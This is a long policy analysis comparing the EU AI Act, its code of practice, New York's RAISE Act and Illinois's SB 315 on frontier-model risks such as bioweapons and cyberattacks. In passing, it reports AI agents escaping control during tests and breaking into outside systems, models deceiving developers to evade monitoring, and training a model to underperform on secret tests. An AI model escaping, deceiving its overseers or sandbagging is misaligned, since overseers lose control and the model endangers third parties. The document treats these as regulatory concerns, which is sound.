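The laws' definitions also seem to leave a serious gap that changing the computing threshold would not close. Under the definition that accompanies the European Union's *Recital 111*, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. New York and Illinois likewise require broad training data and general output. A model that can only write DNA would fail these tests however much computing its developer used. The Commission could not use its power of designation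 either, because that power applies only to general-purpose models.

A chatbot might repeat chemistry from a public textbook, including some that would be useful to a person making a weapon. The state laws exclude this risk if the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the laws' term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival chatbot that gives the same answers. Europe has no such exclusion, but repeating a textbook would hardly lower the barriers significantly. The European code does let a developer treat its model as similarly safe to one already on the market if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on the relevant tests and creates no materially different danger.

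The exclusion is harder to apply when the chatbot does more than repeat public information. It might collect facts from 40 papers, put them in order and explain why the user's last attempt failed. Each fact is public, but the finished plan may not exist anywhere else. A developer would argue that the information is accessible, while the state would argue that its form is new. I think the state's reading is better, because the exclusion refers to form and because troubleshooting is much of what a novice lacks. The developer's reading could leave much of the biological danger outside the law.

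Suppose a model acting on its own breaks into a payment company and destroys property worth $950 million, without hurting anyone. In Europe this could plainly count as a large-scale attack. In New York and Illinois, the answer depends on whether the risk is judged before or after the attack. Before the attack, the test is what harm was foreseeable. A model that can do $950 million of damage can presumably do a little more, so the developer should have treated the risk as catastrophic.

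After the attack, the exact amount of damage matters more. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. At $950 million, the developer could argue that no such harm occurred, and might not have to report the attack unless another part of the definition applies. The definition also covers loss of control of a model, and tampering with or theft of its weights, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Injury isn't required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

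The lawyers would also argue over the total damage. New York does not count a fall in share value, which could easily exceed the direct damage if the victim is a listed company. Both states count only harm from a single incident, so it would matter whether ten attacks by copies of one model, each causing $200 million in damage, were one incident or ten.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. A small firm downloads them, removes the safeguards with a little fine-tuning and releases the result. The altered model is still a frontier model in both New York and Illinois, because the original training counts toward its computing total. It is less clear whether the small firm is a frontier developer. New York's definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the firm's own computing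 counts. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using enough computing power to meet the definition of such a model, and that definition includes the earlier training. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the original training counts toward the small firm's total, though the firm would probably have too little revenue to face the main duties.

In Europe the small firm would probably fall outside the rules too. The European Commission states in its *General FAQ* that not every modification should count as creating a new model. Its guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of about a third of the original training computation, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. That leaves the original developer, which should consider how easily others could remove the model's safeguards, according to both recital 110 and the code. It has to do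 this before publishing the weights because it cannot recall them afterwards.

### Public numbers and classified tests

A public compute threshold is useful mainly because a developer can check before training whether a model will exceed it. The company knows how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can hire staff and plan tests in advance. Officials can compare the company's estimate with the size of the data centre, and outsiders can argue that the threshold is wrong.

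A threshold based on training computation may well be wrong after a few years. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. If efficiency doubled every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2027. An equally dangerous model would fall outside the state laws almost immediately and outside the EU presumption within four years. Developers can also get more from a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and the training totals don't include that computation. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can also keep a model below a threshold, since the small model may need relatively little training of its own. A developer might do any of this to save money, without intending to avoid the law.

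Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when technical progress makes it necessary, though the figure was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026. The amendments are meant to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which could mean raising it as the best models grow. To track a fixed danger, such as serious help with a pathogen, the Commission would instead have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. New York and Illinois put 10^26 in the statutory definition, but their agencies can recommend changes in annual reports, which begin in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

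A capability test avoids most of these problems because it measures what people worry about. If a small or distilled model can break into well-defended computers, it fails the test however little its training cost. There are also good reasons to keep a cyber test secret, since publishing the tasks could help attackers and let developers train a model to do badly on those tasks without reducing its general skill.

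But because the threshold is secret, a company cannot work out for itself whether its next model will pass it. The test can also only be run on an existing model, so the company gets no firm answer until it has paid for training. Officials could move the threshold to favour or punish a particular developer, and the public would struggle to notice. Executive Order 14409 reduces companies' uncertainty a little, because developers can ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, and agencies may share their assessments. The uncertainty also matters little to companies while participation is voluntary. If Congress attached penalties to the same classified threshold, companies would reasonably object that they could not know what the law required of them.

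The European combination is the most sensible of the four designs. Most developers can tell from a public number whether the rules cover their model, and a model can be added or removed based on evidence of its capabilities. The design is weakest at catching dangerous models below 10^25, because their developers have little reason to look for high-impact capabilities. The Commission or its scientific panel would probably have to find these models themselves.

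## The European Union: a duty to assess and reduce the risk

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk, usually one trained with more than 10^25 operations, has duties that begin before the model goes on sale and continue afterwards. Article 2, reprinted by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), applies these duties to every company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. They also apply to developers that publish their model's weights under an open licence, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

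### Notification and the four duties

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice should often arrive before the model is finished. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, handles these notices.

The main duties are in Article 55, which appears in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The developer has to:

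1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. protect the model and the computers that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, which tests to run or how many days a company has to report an incident. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of this detail. It divides the duties into ten commitments, starting with a written safety framework. The framework describes how the company assesses risks, how much risk it accepts and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It also estimates when the company's models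 will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far.

A company that signs the code must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must then check at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

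### A biological risk on its way to release

Suppose a company that has signed the code is training a model unusually good at biology, and a beginner might use it to produce a known virus. The company must assess this risk, because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is one of the four risks the code requires every signatory to consider. It starts by writing scenarios, such as one in which a student with access to a laboratory asks the model to explain each failed step.

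The company then gathers evidence from tests of the model and from outside sources, such as published research, past incidents and interviews with experts. The code mentions question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which would include trials like the one with 153 novices, but it does not require any one method. The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate can be as rough as "moderate" or as exact as a range of probabilities with the damage in euros.

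The company compares the result with the risk tiers in its framework. Each tier must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. Suppose the company sets the tier for serious help to beginners at 80% on a test of laboratory know-how, and the model scores 74%. The code requires a safety margin, because testers may not have found everything the model can do and users may find ways around the safeguards. With a margin of ten points, the company must treat the model as having reached the tier.

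The provider may still release the model if it adds the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or limit the biology features to laboratories it has vetted. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to break them. Refusals would therefore offer little protection in a model with published weights, because users could remove them with further training.

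After adding safeguards, the company again identifies and analyses the risks and compares them with its risk tiers. It may proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. This condition applies to developing and using the model as well as selling it, so a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable could have to stop training until it has fixed the problem.

Before release, the company writes a model report that explains why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable events would undermine that conclusion. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials don't have to rely on the company's summary. It also compares the risk with and without the safeguards. The company may black out passages only where a national security law requires it. That exception could apply if the US government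 classifies an American developer's test results.

The AI Office receives the report by the day of release. If it believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer decides whether to release the model and doesn't need EU approval, but officials can challenge the decision afterwards.

### Outside evaluators and incident deadlines

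A signatory that releases a model without an independent outside evaluation has to justify this in its report. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already on the market. The evaluators get the most capable version on sale and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Access like SecureBio's to GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore no longer entirely up to the developer, although the developer still writes the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

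The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on what the model caused, directly or indirectly:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

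The time limit starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that.

These deadlines work better for cyber attacks than for biological weapons. If someone tries to grow a virus with the model's help and fails, nobody is hurt, and the attempt does not seem to fit any row of the table. It would probably count as a near miss, which can oblige the developer to revise its model report, but only within a "reasonable amount of time". The code therefore sets no firm deadline for reporting a failed attempt, even though such a report might come early enough to prevent an attack.

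Each signatory names the kinds of attackers it means to protect the model's weights from, including its own staff. It must protect the weights until it deletes or publishes them. A model less capable than one already available for download is exempt, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Who signed the code

Companies that do not sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses, according to the text of Article 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company that follows it might still have done too little. Breaking the code does not automatically mean breaking the law. Signing gives a company a way to show compliance that officials already know, and the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account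 when setting a fine.

Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta therefore avoids the code's deadlines and its five random samples. But Article 55 still applies to any Meta model with systemic risk, and Meta would have to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

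### What the Commission can do

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models on the market before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and the company discuss the company's methods. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as a first tool of choice and adds that the office may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient. There are four main ones:

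- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The company must give access, which can include source code.
- Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it.
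- Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, including some start-ups that could train a dangerous model. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice. A company that refuses to hand over documents or open a model for evaluation can face as large a fine as one that breaches the main duties.

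Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act does not make a company wait for the result. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. That takes time, so a dangerous model could be on sale for weeks before officials have the evidence to act.

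If a company offers safeguards during talks with the Commission, Article 93 also allows the Commission to make the offer binding by a formal decision and close the case. The company can then no longer drop the safeguards by changing its published policy.

Officials also have sources of information besides the companies themselves. Engineers and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A business that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer under Article 89. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the Commission, can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, so a virologist with no connection to the company would have to report a concern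 another way.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Most of the letters therefore seem to have concerned copyright and transparency, not weapons.

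Although the letters were titled "Simple request for information", Mondaq treats requests to model developers as legally binding, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to comply with one. The Act does let a company leave a simple request unanswered for some AI systems built on top of models.

The break-in at Hugging Face and three similar intrusions by Anthropic's models during tests soon became the main subject. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about OpenAI's agents and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it could examine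 the most advanced models without relying on their developers, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

In October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss of control. A few days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the office could only have asked again, whereas an incomplete answer to a formal request could cost the companies money.

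The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. By then, it had not fined anyone or ordered any company to withdraw a model under these rules.

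Four months is a short time for a regulator, and information requests are the normal first step. The first serious cases arose from cyber attacks that the companies had already disclosed. The Commission has not yet shown publicly whether it would overrule a developer's judgement about a biological risk, and such a case would be much harder to prove.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a substantial defence, because the break-ins happened during tests and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters that this means the Act does not cover testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complain that this gap leaves Europeans "unprotected".

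The Commission disagrees. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier argues that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official took a narrower position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model has escaped and affected the European market. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

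Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to assess risks during development when they signed the code, although a code cannot extend the law it rests on. However, Article 55 binds providers, and under the Act a provider is a company that puts a model on the market. The Commission's case is therefore strongest if the model that escaped was already on sale in Europe or was a version of one that was, and weak if the company kept the model entirely to itself.

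This gap matters more for cyber attacks than for biological weapons. An unreleased model can break into the computers of a company on the other side of the world, but it cannot help an outsider grow a virus unless someone steals the model or lets the outsider use it.

### Objections to the European approach

Critics of the code object that it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, a feature CSET also discusses. Two companies with equally dangerous models could both follow the code and reach opposite decisions. The code's defenders reply that a company must set its risk tiers in advance, so it can't quietly change them when a launch is near. A company can change its framework, but it must log how and why, and the AI Office receives the new version within days. A change like Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold would have to appear in that log if it changed the company's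 framework under the code.

The reply deals with sudden changes but not with a threshold that was too high from the start. In that case, the Commission would have to show that the company's whole assessment fell short of Article 55. Officials may find it much easier to punish a company for a missing report than for a bad judgement.

Staffing is another weakness. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, and by October the whole office had about 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express. Benifei considers this nowhere near enough. The office can get help from the scientific panel's 60 experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and companies are legally required to produce most of the evidence themselves. But its staff still have to read that evidence, and signatories normally update the reports on their most capable models at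 least every six months. If the office can't check the claims in those reports, it is largely trusting the developers.

More staff would not solve the problem of getting access to models. The EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the US government issued export control orders, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again. The same official thought that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. The EU can do little with a right to inspect a model while another government forbids the company to hand it over. The Commission could still keep such a model off the European market, but that wouldn't stop an attacker elsewhere from using it.

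Developers, by contrast, complain that the rules ask too much. Testing, outside evaluators and long reports cost money and can delay a release. Samwald and colleagues tried to limit the burden by letting smaller companies give less detail and by relaxing several requirements for models no more dangerous than existing ones. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, has published a sample framework that anyone may copy. The cost seems modest beside that of training a model above 10^25 operations. Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act is harder to dismiss, because the Act leaves so much undefined that any detailed code would add something to it. But a company that objects can decline to sign and instead defend its own method, as Meta has chosen to do.

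The Act also does little for victims. The EU shelved a separate proposal that would have made it easier to hold AI developers liable for harm, and the four members of Parliament want the EU to close that gap.

Finally, the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission would have had little authority to supervise such systems anyway. A general-purpose model on public sale is still covered if an army also buys it, because its use is not exclusively military. But a system built only for a defence ministry is outside the Act even if it could help design a weapon, and only the weapons treaties would still bind the government that ordered it.

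## New York and Illinois: a duty to publish a safety plan and follow it

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, require large AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Legislators in both states worked from California's SB 53, which has required published plans since January 2026. New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and Illinois also requires an outside audit.

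In December 2026, companies did not yet have to comply with either law. The duties start in stages:

| Duty | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the state (large developers) | By 1 January 2027 | By 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents (all frontier developers) | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a report on each new model (all frontier developers) | From 1 January 2027 | Probably from 1 January 2027 |
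| Publish a safety plan and follow it (large developers) | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (large developers) | No such duty | From 1 January 2028 |

It is unclear when the Illinois duty to produce model reports starts. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets no separate date for it, so it should start when the law takes effect. But large developers must summarise in these reports the risk assessments they made under their safety plans, and they don't need those plans until 2028. A company could argue that it has nothing to summarise before then.

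New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that this is true wherever the company has its headquarters, so a Californian or Chinese developer that sells to New Yorkers can have the same duties as a local one. Academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt.

### What the plan must contain

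Both laws call the plan a frontier AI framework and list ten subjects for it. The most relevant to weapons are how the developer:

- sets and tests the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies safeguards to a model that reaches them, and reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
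- protects unreleased weights from theft, including by its own staff;
- manages the risks of using its models internally, such as a model getting around oversight.

The list does not mention biology, chemistry or hacking, so a plan has to cover them only where they fall under the definition of catastrophic risk. It must therefore address a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, but it may leave out cyber attacks that a person supervises.

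New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while Illinois requires the company only to describe how it "approaches" them. The difference could matter because a company would find it hard to violate a plan that makes no specific commitments.

Large developers must also "comply with" their plans, but they can change them. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and neither law states which version binds it in the meantime. A company might loosen its plan, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. The state would probably argue that the duty is to follow a published plan, so the old version applies until the new one is online. Even under that reading, the company only has to post the new plan and its reasons before the release, and no official has to accept those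 reasons.

The New York and Illinois laws are clearer than the EU AI Act about covering models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the EU AI Act does not cover tests before release. Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk include developing and storing a model, and both require the plan to address internal use.

### Reports and registration

Anyone who releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report by the day of release. A small developer's report needs little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card like OpenAI's is enough if it contains this information.

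Companies may black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not a violation. Large developers also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

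A company must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. In New York, this alert does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

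These deadlines are shorter than most in the European code of practice, but fewer events trigger them. A company that signed the code has to report any theft of model weights within five days, while New York and Illinois require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count unless it hurt someone, did more than $1 billion in damage or involved a model deceiving its developer.

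Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state. In New York, the statement lists contacts, offices and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more. The fees cover the supervising office's costs. The statement identifies the company but does not have to show that its models are safe, so the requirement is only a little like a licence.

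### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to check whether they have met the law's requirements on safety plans and model reports. New York and California have no equivalent. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

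An auditor could catch a company that skipped a biological test it had promised in its plan. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its plan, so a company that follows a careless plan would pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason not to upset a client.

### Supervisors, penalties and whistleblowers

New York's supervisor is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, and opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. It is still very small, and made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations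 and capital, will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois gave the job to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which works with the state's attorney general.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which in both states go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois figures. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue, while the European Commission could fine it 3%. A company racing closely with a competitor might well accept such a penalty in order to launch early.

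New York's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones have to report incidents too. The attorney general would have to rely on more general powers against a small developer that hid an incident. A large developer that does not register owes the unpaid fees and $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

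Victims of an attack cannot sue under either law. New York's law leaves their rights under other laws intact, so they could still sue for negligence and use the company's failure to follow its plan as evidence.

Officials will mostly see what companies write about themselves, so they depend on employees to tell them when the documents are wrong. Illinois's SB 315 explicitly protects these employees. It gives staff who deal with the risk of critical incidents an internal reporting process, and the state's Whistleblower Act now forbids retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, though the state's general labour law protects employees who report lawbreaking. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to use a confidential complaints portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI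 Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. In November 2026 she set up a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act.

### How the RAISE Act changed

The New York legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

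The most important loss was a limit on releasing models. The original bill barred developers from any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to a summary published by Granted AI. The final law has no comparable duty to reach a safe result. The maximum penalties also fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The version that Hochul signed in December defines a reportable incident more widely, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

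Two smaller changes also weakened the law. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the original bill required a plan specific enough for a reader to tell easily whether the company had followed it. Without that requirement, a company is safer with a vague plan than a specific one. The original bill also covered crimes that an AI system commits with "limited human intervention", which would have included some attacks that a person partly directs. The final law covers only crimes committed without meaningful human oversight. Earlier drafts had also included outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState.

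In return, New York gained a supervising office funded by developers, who must also register and report regularly on internal use. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50. The rule against false statements and the duty to justify changes to a plan also match California's approach, which makes the law easier for companies to follow.

Hochul's objection was partly reasonable, since a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk, but courts apply equally vague standards in negligence cases. The final law is easier to enforce because officials mainly have to compare what a company did with what it wrote, though this leaves them much less to enforce when a company wrote very little.

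### A dangerous finding before release

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model in March 2027. Three weeks before the launch, its tests show that the model could guide a biology student through producing a dangerous virus.

In New York, the company must follow its own plan. If it committed in the plan to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, releasing such a model without them is a violation. If it committed only to "consider" safeguards, it can consider them and then release the model without them. By release day, it must publish a summary of the risk assessment and its result, though it can black out details that would help an attacker. It must not claim that the model poses no serious biological risk.

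The company does not have to warn the state before the launch. The finding is not a critical safety incident, because the model has not yet harmed anyone. The confidential summaries cover only risks from internal use. If staff already use the model, the next summary might mention the danger, but it may not be due until after the launch. DIGIT could therefore learn about the finding from the company's website on the day the model goes on sale.

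Illinois requires less in March 2027. The company must be registered, must not mislead anyone about the risk and probably has to publish a model report, but it does not yet need a safety plan. If the launch were in March 2028, the company would also have to follow its safety plan, and an auditor would later check whether it had, possibly months after the public started using the model.

Neither law prohibits releasing a model on the ground that it is dangerous. If its plan contained few firm commitments, the company could disclose the finding, release the model and still comply with both laws. Under the European code, the company could release the model only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the Commission could challenge that judgement.

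Disclosure may still stop some releases. Few companies would want to announce that their new product helps students make viruses, since customers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers would all read the report. But having to disclose the results also gives a company a reason to test less thoroughly. Although the plan must describe how the company assesses the risk, neither law sets a minimum standard for the tests.

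### The dispute over preemption

A week before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous AI rules.

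Congress can preempt, or override, state law by statute, but an executive order does not have the same force, as Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out. The RAISE Act and SB 315 therefore stand unless Congress overrides them, a court strikes them down or the states repeal them.

The order gives the task force two main arguments. One is that state AI laws interfere with trade between the states. New York's law applies only to models with some connection to New York, which may help the state's defence. The Supreme Court was also fairly tolerant of state laws that affect this trade in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though most of the farms were in other states.

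The other argument, based on freedom of speech, may be more serious for these laws, because requiring a company to publish a safety plan compels it to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social-media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. New York and Illinois could reply that a test result on biological weapons is a fact about a product, closer to a warning on a medicine than to an opinion about speech. That reply is weaker for a company's views on how much risk is acceptable.

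The Trump administration also wants Congress to replace the states' laws with a comprehensive federal law. Businesses that support this often complain about a "patchwork" of state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also uses that word. For frontier developers, the complaint is rather weak so far, because the three states' laws use nearly the same definitions and a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. New York and Illinois also let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if one exists.

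But the laws could diverge. Hochul has already suggested that New York could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Illinois legislators seem to accept that differing rules are a problem, since SB 315 bars the state's cities and counties from regulating AI, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

A better argument for a national rule is that states lack the knowledge to judge these weapons. Some of the evidence about biological and nuclear weapons is classified, and assessing it takes the federal government's laboratories and intelligence agencies, which are beyond a state office that hired its first full-time employee in September. There is also a democratic objection, since voters in the other 47 states had no say in the three laws that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes as essentially a national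 framework.

Supporters of state action reply that Congress has had years to pass its own rules. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said the states were creating a common benchmark "as the federal government lags behind", according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. The Illinois sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, argued for acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Her bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, so state rules have support in both parties. State laws also survive a change of president, unlike the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump ended on his first day in office.

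Whether preemption would make the public safer depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal statute with stronger duties, enforced by people with access to secret evidence, would improve on all three state laws. If Congress only cancelled them, developers would have no duty under American law to publish a safety plan or follow it. Congress could also set a minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage, but developers would then still face different rules from state to state, which supporters of a single rule want to avoid.

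## Voluntary commitments by companies and governments, and how far they were kept

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the voluntary promises American developers have made since 2023 would remain in place. Governments drew up most of them with the companies, usually around a summit or a White House event. The companies have kept some and dropped at least one important promise.

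| Promise | Who made it | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risk | Cyber risk | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Test for biological, chemical and radiological risks | Test for help with finding and exploiting software flaws | No one |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments, for developers to adopt | Test for all four | Test for offensive capabilities | No one, though companies can fill in a public questionnaire |
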